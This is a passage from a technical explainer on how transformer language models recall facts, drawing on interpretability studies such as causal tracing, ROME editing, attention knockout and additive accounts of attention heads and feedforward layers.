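The rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models, well above the rate at other positions. For Iron Man, the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

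The measure is loose, because a word that appears near a subject on Wikipedia isn't necessarily a fact about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The logit lens also works less well in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain the whole rise, since the rate keeps growing in the last layers, where the lens works better.

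These words could come from the subject's own token vectors, from attention or from feedforward layers. The token vectors contribute little. The average of a subject's token vectors had an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, and even the best single token averaged 19.3% and 28.6%.

To separate the other two sources, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the attention outputs or the feedforward outputs at the subject's last token, across ten consecutive layers, and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early feedforward outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

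Enrichment depends on the early feedforward layers, but zeroing ten of them also disturbs the later ones, so the 88% doesn't measure how many facts those ten layers store. Individual neurons provide more direct evidence. For the ice hockey player Brett Hull, a strongly active neuron in layer 4 promotes "Hockey", "NHL" and "ESPN". For Beats Music, one in layer 20 promotes "Apple" and "iPod". Geva and colleagues found these examples by hand and did not measure how common they are. The words promoted by the first neuron also fit thousands of other athletes, so a state can gain many related words before it contains much that is specific to one person.

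### How attention extracts the answer

Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event whenever the top token of attention's output at the final position matched the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, and feedforward layers did so for 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%.

The comparison puts feedforward layers at a disadvantage. A layer that makes "Warsaw" the top prediction by promoting all capitals counts as extracting it only if "Warsaw" is also the top token in the layer's own output.

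Geva and colleagues then combined the count with attention knockout in GPT-2 XL:

| Tokens the final position can't read | Queries with extraction by attention |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the final position itself | 44.4% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% |

Attention needs both the subject and the state at the final position, which by then contains the relation. The 30.2% in the second row is high for a model without direct access to the subject. In some of these cases, the answer may reach the final position through the tokens in between, and in others it may be easy to guess from the relation.

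The attention head selects the answer from many candidates in the subject's state, rather than copying a token that already ranks first there. Geva and colleagues looked up the answer's rank in the subject's state for every extraction event and found an average of 999.5, whereas the answer ranks first in the attention output. The average may be far from the typical rank, since a few answers ranked in the tens of thousands could produce it. A low rank also doesn't mean that the fact is hard to extract, because a head multiplies the state by its own matrices and can use a direction that barely affects the unembedding's scores.

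Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues fed the attention layers the subject's state from an early layer instead of the current one, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Doing the same to the other tokens had a weaker effect, so the words that express the relation seem to need little processing before attention can use them.

Some of the facts appear to be stored in the attention heads. Each head applies a fixed matrix to the vectors it attends to. Multiplying this matrix by the token embeddings on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table of scores, where each row shows which tokens the head would promote given only one token's embedding. Geva and colleagues looked for heads whose table has the answer among the top ten tokens in the row for any of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3%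 in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

One of these heads maps "iPod" to "Apple". Another, which extracts the answer for at least a tenth of all queries, maps "Korean" to "Seoul" and "Japanese" to "Tokyo", so GPT-2 XL stores some links between countries and capitals in attention weights. Other mappings are closer to guesses based on the form of a name, such as a head that maps "van" to "Amsterdam" for the theologian Philippus van Limborch. The method is approximate because the heads receive enriched states in a real run, not bare token vectors. Chughtai and colleagues later sorted extracting heads by whether they respond to the subject, the relation or both.

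### Causal tracing

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had reached a related conclusion with a form of patching called causal tracing. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researcher saves all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise on the token vectors of "The Space Needle" usually makes the model lose the answer.
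3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved state back. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state contributes.

Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only feedforward outputs and 1.6 by restoring only attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final token.

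Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the later feedforward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from one of the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer still did. The effect of restoring a low-layer state must therefore depend on the feedforward layers in between. They proposed that feedforward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies these facts to the final position.

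Geva and colleagues attribute more of the factual recall to the early feedforward layers and the attention heads' own weights than the causal tracing study does, but the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer, and a state in layer 15 already includes everything the earlier layers have added. Geva and colleagues removed outputs to find which additions the later state depends on.

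To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues edited facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). Let W be the matrix that turns a feedforward layer's neuron activations into its output, and let z be the activations for the subject. The layer then outputs Wz. To make it output a different vector t, which leads the model to a new answer, one can replace W with

W′ = W + (t − Wz)zᵀ / (zᵀz)

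Multiplying out gives W′z = t, and activations perpendicular to z give the same output as before. ROME adds a correction, based on activations from Wikipedia text, that reduces side effects on other subjects. On a standard set of questions, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Meng and colleagues argued that the success of such edits supports the view that middle feedforward layers store facts.

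### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that this support is weak. If ROME works because it edits the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that for many of them the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range editing methods normally use. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared how well each edit worked with how strong the tracing effect was at that layer.

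The correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the default for ROME. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

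Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have added. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer could store the fact, even if the model had stored it elsewhere. They still consider causal tracing informative about where states contain a fact, but they object to using edits as evidence of where the model stores it. This objection doesn't apply to the 2023 knockout experiments, which remove outputs and change no weights.

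A better method of locating facts may still help with editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to replace facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. To find the layers that enrich the subject, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the athlete's state and picked the feedforward layers where accuracy rose fastest. Edits confined to these layers held up better when the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form, or retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

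Guo and colleagues suspect that causal tracing favours the parts that extract a fact, so edits guided by it leave the old fact in the subject's state, where a differently worded prompt can still retrieve it. This supports the division into enrichment and extraction, though the evidence again comes from how well edits work.

### Enrichment in newer models

The two sites that Meng and colleagues found recur in many later models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), using a fast approximation to patching, reports them in every language model it tested. Early layers matter at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers matter at the end of the prompt. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also show both sites when the subject is a picture. Three models of the LLaVA family, which add image input to an existing language model, do not use the early site for pictures. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal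 tracing on Gemma-2-2B and found the clearest contrast between feedforward layers and attention in layers 3 to 10.

Qwen models are the main complication, because removing early attention outputs does great damage in most of them. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which reported that result, also describes a second test, which restored a state but held one layer's attention or feedforward output at its corrupted value. The layer was the one where the tracing effect was most concentrated:

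| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without the feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen looks much like Llama. The study gives more weight to removing outputs than to blocking attention, because information can get around a single blocked layer. Both results would make sense if early attention in Qwen assembles a name from its fragments and the feedforward layers then look up facts about the whole name. Removing attention would then prevent the lookup even though attention stores no facts, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

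Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how much enrichment a single fact needs. They ran 2,000 CounterFact prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and another 2,000 through Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's state after a given layer, so that all later layers saw the same version of it. On average, the model could still answer when they froze the state after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, so enrichment for a given fact ends early.

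Next they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject, while giving the other layers states from a prompt about a different subject. A typical fact needed several layers, and the model could skip at least one layer in between in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of facts, they also found a second set of layers that led to the same answer, usually larger and deeper in the network.

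Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recalling a fact takes several successive steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. They don't know whether the model uses the second route in ordinary runs or only when an experimenter blocks the first.

### The relation at the final position

Newer models also provide evidence for the step that brings the relation to the final position. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) recorded the output of each attention head just before the model produces the second entity in a sentence. They trained a simple classifier to tell five relations apart from five examples of each. Its accuracy was about 90% in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when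 they kept only the part of the heads' output that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, as the three-step account requires, though a classifier can't show that the model uses this information.

The order in which the final position uses the subject and the relation varies between models. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, applied attention knockout to Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-2, and adapted it to Mamba, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using standard attention. In all of these models, the final position depended on information from the subject in the later-middle layers. GPT-2 relied on the relation mostly in very early layers, while the Mamba models relied on it in late ones.

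Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked models which continent a country is in. They separated the part of the final position's state that identifies the requested country from the part that represents the continent. In Qwen-2.5-3B, changing the country part altered the answer while the continent part was still forming. In a related test with two countries in each prompt, the layers where the two parts mattered partly overlapped in Gemma, and changing the country part in Llama had no effect over any sustained range of layers.

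### Where the account does not apply

All three steps concern facts that the model learned in training. If the prompt itself gives a dog's name as Pepper and then asks for it, the model doesn't need to retrieve a stored fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested such prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Blocking the final position from attending to "dog" in the question did not reduce the benefit of having the name in the prompt. Blocking it from attending to "Pepper" removed 59% of that benefit, and only in the last five layers.

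Diffusion language models fill in masked words anywhere in a text, and their attention can read in both directions. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that the first attention layer of LLaDA-8B adds the wording of the relation to the subject's state. The next eight feedforward layers then use this combined state to look up the fact. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation in that first layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained.

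In "Beats Music is owned by", a GPT model can't tailor the facts it adds at the subject to the relation, because the relation comes after the subject and attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens. In "The capital of Poland is", attention can carry information from "capital" to "Poland", so the early feedforward layers could promote "Warsaw" in particular and not just facts about Poland in general. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders in Llama and Qwen and saw no strong difference, but few of their prompts put the subject first.

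## Summed contributions at the final position

When Chughtai and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country with no link to the Colosseum, and Rome is the city where it stands. Both should rank low if attention heads fetched only the requested fact from the subject's state.

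"Summing Up the Facts" explains factual recall as the sum of several separate contributions to the final position. Some depend on the subject and others on the relation, and both kinds raise the score of the correct answer.

### Facts about the subject and answers to the relation

For a fact with subject s, relation r and attribute a, Chughtai and colleagues define two sets. S contains every attribute that some relation connects with s, and R contains every attribute that answers r for some subject. For Germany and "has the capital city of", S includes "German", "Rhine" and "BMW", and R includes "London", "Rome" and "Canberra". Both sets include "Berlin", so a model that raises the attributes in S and those in R separately raises "Berlin" twice.

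They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, and ten of the prompts were about capitals. They used GPT-4 to produce long lists of candidates for S and R, then filtered the lists by hand. They kept prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually ranked first.

### Splitting a head's output by source token

Direct logit attribution gives each attention head one score per token. This can't show whether a head that raises "Berlin" got its information from "Germany" or from "capital city". But a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so the score splits too:

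score of w = Σ α_k (e_w · M x_k)

Here α_k is the head's attention weight on position k, x_k is the normalised state there, M is the head's fixed matrix and e_w is the unembedding vector of w. Chughtai and colleagues sum the terms for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens separately.

They then compare the two sums for the correct answer, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. If the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's, the head is a subject head for that relation. If the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much, it is a relation head. All others are mixed heads. For example, a head that gets 2.0 from the subject and 0.1 from the relation is a subject head, but one that gets 2.0 and 0.5 is mixed.

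They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. They also found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

### Subject, relation and mixed heads

Subject heads extract particular kinds of fact about the subject, often regardless of the question. One head in layer 22 raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan, and still boosts it significantly when the prompt asks which country he is from. Another, in layer 17, raises "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "USA" and "Chicago" for Jordan. A head in layer 21 that extracts athletes' sports raises "fight" for the Colosseum.

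Geva and colleagues proposed that the relation, once it reaches the final position, determines which fact the heads extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads that work this way, all for facts about countries. The layer-17 head is one of them, since it attends to the subject more strongly when the expected answer is a country or city.

Relation heads raise many members of R. For "England has the capital city of", the strongest one ranks "city" first, "London" eighth and "Paris" 25th. The tokens it raises barely change with the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with those from a prompt about another athlete, the model did no worse on average at naming the sport. The same swap slightly reduced the right answer's lead in questions about countries.

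Mixed heads draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head in layer 22 adds 0.397 to "basketball" from the subject's tokens, more than it adds to any other token. From the relation's tokens, it adds 1.026 to "basketball" but 1.082 to "games". In total, it adds 1.427 to "basketball", more than the 1.354 it adds to "games".

### Feedforward layers raise the whole class

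Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all the feedforward layers at the final position and measured the sum's direct effect. They found class promotion, meaning that the sum raised many members of R and did so by amounts that varied little with the subject. It boosted the correct answer less than other members.

For the prompt "England has the capital city of", the five tokens that the feedforward layers raised most were "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham", "Belfast" and "Cincinnati". "Warsaw" came 32nd, and "London" wasn't among the first 51. For the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, "Niger" came first, and "France" wasn't in the top 50.

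The class in the first example is closer to "city" than to "capital", since neither Birmingham nor Cincinnati is a capital. The absence of "London" is surprising if the layers simply promote cities. It may be absent because the layers correct the relation heads' bias towards famous places such as London and Paris.

Another possible reason is that the sum over all layers hides differences between them. A middle layer could raise the score of "London" while the last layers lower it, as the last two feedforward layers of GPT-2 do with the leading token. Measuring each layer separately for many countries would show whether this happens.

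Chughtai and colleagues also tested effects that pass through later components. For sports, swapping all the feedforward outputs at the final position between prompts about different athletes made little difference on average. The swap mattered for some other relations, and they leave those cases unexplained.

### How the total can pick the answer

Suppose the four contributors add these amounts to the logits in a question about the capital of Poland:

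| Contributor | Warsaw | Polish | London | city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Feedforward layers | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

"Warsaw" doesn't rank first in any single contribution, but it ranks first in the total, with a probability of 83% if these are the only tokens. The feedforward layers give "London" the highest score, but they also raise "Warsaw" above words that aren't cities. Without them, "Warsaw" and "city" would tie at 8.

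Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components each contribute directly and positively to the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the average token.
2. The components differ in kind, so they raise meaningfully different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if it isn't the top token of each component alone.

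The paper's toy example is a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant term subtracts 1.5, so the total is positive only for multiples of 6. The second condition excludes a model that only adds two copies of the same circuit to become more confident.

In Pythia-2.8B, subject heads supply 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feedforward layers 30%, excluding several components that lower it. These shares measure how much each contributor raises the answer's logit relative to the average token's. An increase that "London" also receives still counts in full, so the shares don't show which contributor distinguishes Warsaw from London.

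Chughtai and colleagues also removed each contributor's direct effect on the logits while leaving the input to later layers unchanged, so that other components couldn't compensate. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, so higher is worse:

| Relation | Normal loss | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
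| Capital city | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Country of a landmark | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For capitals, removing the feedforward contribution raised the loss most, equivalent to the typical probability of the right capital falling from about 24% to 1%. So these layers matter a great deal even though they don't favour the right capital.

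### Is this a capital-of function?

Merullo and colleagues describe the feedforward step in GPT-2 Medium as applying get_capital(x) to a country. If GPT-2 Medium works like Pythia-2.8B, that description overstates what the layer does. The layer would raise the scores of city names, and attention heads would supply the information that favours Warsaw over Beijing. This would also explain how one fixed vector could work for both Poland and China.

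The two studies are compatible, but they measured different things. Merullo and colleagues followed one layer's effect on the country and its capital, whereas Chughtai and colleagues summed all the layers and compared many possible answers. The second comparison tests whether the layer picks out a particular capital.

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku also separate the class from the particular answer. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they inhibited the features for the word "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened but the Texas features stayed largely unchanged.

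In principle, two attention heads are enough to combine a class with a subject by addition. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model without feedforward layers can recall facts from simple artificial sequences, using one head for the relation and another for the subject. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that large models learn them.

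### Newer models with more specific feedforward outputs

In two later studies, feedforward outputs depended more on the subject or on other details of the question. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Attention mainly copied the subject to the final position, where the feedforward layers raised the scores of all three answers. When Yan and Jia stopped the final position from attending to the subject, the feedforward layers raised those scores less.

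For cities, this could still be class promotion. Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the three correct answers, so a boost for every city in the world would look the same. Without access to the subject, the model might also assign less probability to cities in general.

Song titles are harder to explain this way. The first tokens of "Shape of You" and "Thinking Out Loud" don't belong to any obvious class, so a layer that raises both for Ed Sheeran probably uses information about him. But Yan and Jia caution that they can't tell whether a feedforward layer recalls an answer or amplifies one that earlier components supplied.

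Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) provide a stronger counterexample in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied facts that change with time in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is changed to 2020, it is "Juventus". Both clubs are in R, so raising all clubs equally would not favor the correct one.

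In all four models, the upper feedforward layers at the final position favoured the club for the year in the prompt. To test whether this mattered, Niwa and colleagues added what attention had read from the year in one prompt to a run with the other year. This restored 37% to 49% of the difference in the clubs' relative scores between the two runs. When they held the feedforward outputs fixed, the same addition restored at most 1%.

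Adding one vector for the player and one for the year couldn't give the right club for every player and year, because the year would shift the balance between two clubs equally for every player, even if two players moved between those clubs in opposite directions. Some component has to combine the player and the year nonlinearly, which a feedforward layer can do. Capitals rarely change, so a question about them doesn't require this step.

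Niwa and colleagues still found that effects add on a larger scale. The year affects the answer by two routes, through the subject's state and directly through the final position. They let each route operate alone and then both together. The two separate gains in the right answer's lead summed to within 5% of the joint gain in three models and to 7% less than it in the fourth.

The relation also affected the heads more than in Pythia-2.8B. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation. Removing what these heads read from the subject changed the top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with similar contributions. Heads that retrieve the same fact regardless of the question may therefore be less typical of these newer models.

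### Limits of the additive account

Chughtai and colleagues used prompts that favour clear classes. They excluded answers with synonyms, and most of the rest were common words for things such as sports, countries and cities. They report that the pattern also holds for rarer words, though less clearly in individual components.

Most of their evidence also concerns direct effects on the logits. Two studies from 2026 show how much this can miss. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late attention heads in a Gemma model that had zero direct effect. Removing these heads still changed how strongly the model favored the wrong sign, because they acted through later feedforward layers.

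*Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 attention and feedforward components by their role in factual recall. The first feedforward layer came 11th by direct attribution but first on a measure based on swapping a component's output between prompts. Its swap score was 0.214 when the subject and relation both differed, but 0.081 when the relation was the same. This layer seems to carry mostly information about the relation, which later components use.

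Source-token attribution can also mislead because a state at one position can contain information from another. In Pythia-6.9B, a head in layer 26 raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, though it attends only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete. Earlier heads had apparently copied the athlete's sport to the position of the word "sport", where the layer 26 head read it.

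Some of this copying also occurs in the smaller model. Chughtai and colleagues blocked it for six mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B, using three prompts per head. The correct answer's rank in the part read from the relation got worse in 11 of the 18 cases and improved in three. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so the clean split between subject and relation heads may be partly a feature of small models.

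### Reading the relation from separate heads

If different heads handle different relations, the relation should be easier to identify from each head's output separately than from their sum. Popovič and Färber tested this by training their five-relation classifiers, or probes, on different internal states of the same four models:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy, five examples per relation | Accuracy, one example per relation |
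|---|---|---|
| Attention, each head separately | 89.7–91.1% | 37.6–42.8% |
| Full attention state | 75.1–86.8% | 58.6–65.9% |
| Full feedforward state | 80.4–86.4% | 38.4–70.9% |
| Feedforward state, split by head | 88.4–90.9% | 37.9–40.1% |

For the last row, they passed each head's output through the feedforward layer separately, with the layer's gates held at their normal values as an approximation. This worked nearly as well as reading the heads directly. The advantage with five examples therefore comes mainly from separating the heads, and doesn't show that attention contains more information about the relation than the feedforward layers do.

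Part of the advantage may come from how Popovič and Färber chose the probe's input, which was the 3,000 numbers per relation that best distinguished the examples. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so treating the heads separately gives 32 times as many numbers to choose from as the full attention state. With only one example per relation, the chosen numbers are more likely to fit by chance, which could explain why the separate heads do worse than the full attention state in that case.

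The results also depend on the relation. In a harder test with 16 relations on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 99% for the constellation a star belongs to, but only 40% for "part of". The probe was more precise for relations whose signal it detected in fewer heads.

Popovič and Färber adapted the source-token split to trace the probe's decisions back to words in the prompt. In a sentence about a bridge, the words "crosses the river" contributed strongly to the correct relation, "crosses". The method explains the probe's decision but doesn't show how the model produces its own answer.

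## When the feedforward layers are needed and when attention is enough

If a prompt already contains the word "Warsaw", an attention head can copy it to the final position, and no layer has to turn "Poland" into its capital. Merullo and colleagues call such a task extractive. In an abstractive task, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to recall it from training. Comparing the two kinds of task shows what the late feedforward layers contribute. It also helps reconcile two accounts of recall. In one, attention copies the subject and a feedforward layer turns it into the answer. In the other, attention fetches the answer from an enriched representation of the subject.

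### Removing feedforward layers from the top down

For the colour task, Merullo and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt that differ by a single capital letter. When the worked example gives an object's colour as "Silver", the model should answer "Brown", a token that isn't in the prompt. If the example says "silver" instead, the correct answer is "brown", which the model can copy from the prompt. The two versions of the capitals task match less closely, because the extractive one begins with extra sentences that give the capitals of Somalia and Poland.

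Merullo and colleagues then removed feedforward layers from the top of each model downwards, leaving attention in place. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, they removed the top five, then the top ten. In BLOOM, they removed 24 of the 70 feedforward layers, and with them 39 billion of the model's 176 billion parameters. Extractive accuracy on the colour task fell by 17 percentage points, while abstractive accuracy fell by 73 points, to 1%. In all six models, on both colours and capitals, abstractive accuracy collapsed well before extractive accuracy.

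The logit lens results agree. When the prompt states Poland's capital, "Warsaw" is GPT-2 Medium's top token from layer 16, three layers earlier than in the abstractive version, and "Poland" never ranks first. The X-shaped pattern disappears over the whole set of capitals. Merullo and colleagues note that the model could still be recalling the capital from training, since recalling it and copying it from the prompt both produce "Warsaw". A prompt that gives a false capital would distinguish recall from copying.

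### What removing layers can prove

With a third of its feedforward layers removed, BLOOM still did well on the extractive version of the matched prompts, which has nearly the same words, the same length and the same objects as the other version. This result largely addresses the concern that removing so many layers could ruin any task.

However, "Brown" may simply have had a smaller lead than "brown". Suppose "brown" leads its closest rival by 6 in the extractive version, "Brown" leads by 2 in the abstractive one, and removing the feedforward layers cuts both leads by 3. Only the abstractive version then fails, even though the damage was the same in both. This explanation is less likely because adding the uppercase vector alone to a damaged GPT-2 Medium restored most of the lost accuracy. The wrong answers would also help to test it, but Merullo and colleagues report only accuracy. If a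 damaged model answers "brown" instead of "Brown", it has found the colour and lacks only the capital letter. If it answers with unrelated words, the damage is more general.

The experiment also gives little evidence about where recall happens. Removing a layer deletes its output at every token, so the drop in accuracy could arise at the subject or at the final position. The experiment removes layers from the top down, so the early layers that enrich the subject were still intact when BLOOM's abstractive accuracy reached 1%. The result fits both accounts of recall: the late layers could apply the relation to a copied subject, or make a whole class of answers more likely after attention has fetched the right one.

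Removing layers one at a time locates a function more precisely but can miss one that several layers share. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) used this method on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a layer lowered performance by at most 10% to 30% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but removing certain layers lowered it by 60% to 80% on mathematics. The loss on facts may be small because neighbouring layers do the same work, so the removed layers could still play a part in recall.

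### Copying an answer from the prompt

Late attention layers seem to do most of the copying of names from the prompt. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with 100 names, using prompts such as one that introduces a friend called Einstein and asks for the friend's name. They let the model read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of its 36 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network, but it did with windows in the second half, and with the best of the wider windows it almost always succeeded. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end.

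In another experiment, He and colleagues let the final position attend to the name but blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to it. Almost half the time, the model gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". "George" wasn't in the prompt, so the model must have recalled it. A model can therefore use what it learned in training even in an extractive task, and the information that reaches the final position can identify a person without determining which form of the name the model gives. By the same reasoning, a state that decodes as "Poland" may represent the country rather than hold a copy of the token.

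These experiments show which attention layers fetch the name, but they don't show that attention can work alone, because the feedforward layers kept running. Removing layers from BLOOM gives better evidence on whether it can, though only for the late layers. The construction in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* shows that attention alone can, in principle, handle even abstractive recall.

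### The copied-subject hypothesis

If attention can fetch "Warsaw" from the enriched state of "Poland", it isn't clear why "Poland" should first become the top token at the final position. Merullo and colleagues speculate that some attention heads copy the word that matters most for the next token. If early layers had enriched that word, the heads could pick up the answer with it. Otherwise, they would copy only the bare subject, and later feedforward layers would have to apply the relation. The X-shaped pattern would then be a sign of missing enrichment.

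This is easy to believe for "brown" and "Brown", where the model has no fact to look up. It is less obvious for capital cities, because a well-known country is the kind of subject that early layers should enrich. Merullo and colleagues don't specify when enrichment fails and leave the question to future work.

If the late feedforward layer adds nearly the same vector for every country, that vector can't make the answer Warsaw for Poland and Beijing for China, so the vector copied from the subject must already favour the right capital. One could test this using only the model's weights, by multiplying the token vector of "Poland" by the matrix of a head that copies countries and ranking the capitals by their scores. If the correct capital doesn't come first for most heads and countries, copying the subject and adding a fixed vector can't explain the answers.

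A stronger test would make attention at every layer read the state of "Poland" from before the first feedforward layer, while the rest of the network ran normally. If the hypothesis holds for capitals, "Poland" should still become the top token and "Warsaw" should still replace it. If "Warsaw" disappears, recall depended on enrichment. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test in GPT-2 XL, where giving attention the subject's state from an early layer cut extraction by up to half. But they counted only what attention extracted, so they would have missed any answers that later feedforward layers supplied.

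Such a test should also cover the token after the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports causal tracing on 100 sentences with single-token subjects. In every model tested, the token just after the subject had a larger effect than it did with longer subjects. The paper attributes this to a single token having too little room for facts to accumulate, so that some of the processing happens at the next position. In "What is the capital of Poland?", the next token is the question mark, so holding only the state of "Poland" fixed could leave part of the enrichment in place.

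### Heads that pass on the country

Lv and colleagues used path patching on 225 prompts about capitals to find the attention heads that do the copying in GPT-2 Small. Path patching replaces a head's output with the head's average output over prompts about many countries, and lets the change reach the final state only directly, without passing through other components. If the correct capital's score falls, the head was supplying information about the particular country.

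Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) had the largest positive effect. Both attend mainly to the country's name. The more they attend to it, the further their output points along the country's unembedding vector, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. This traces the argument formation seen through the logit lens to these two heads.

L9H8 does more than copy. When Lv and colleagues multiplied a country's state by this head's matrix and read the result as words, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. For some countries, this worked even with the token vector before any layer had added to it. L9H8 was inactive on questions about which company developed a product, while L10H0 was active on both kinds of question.

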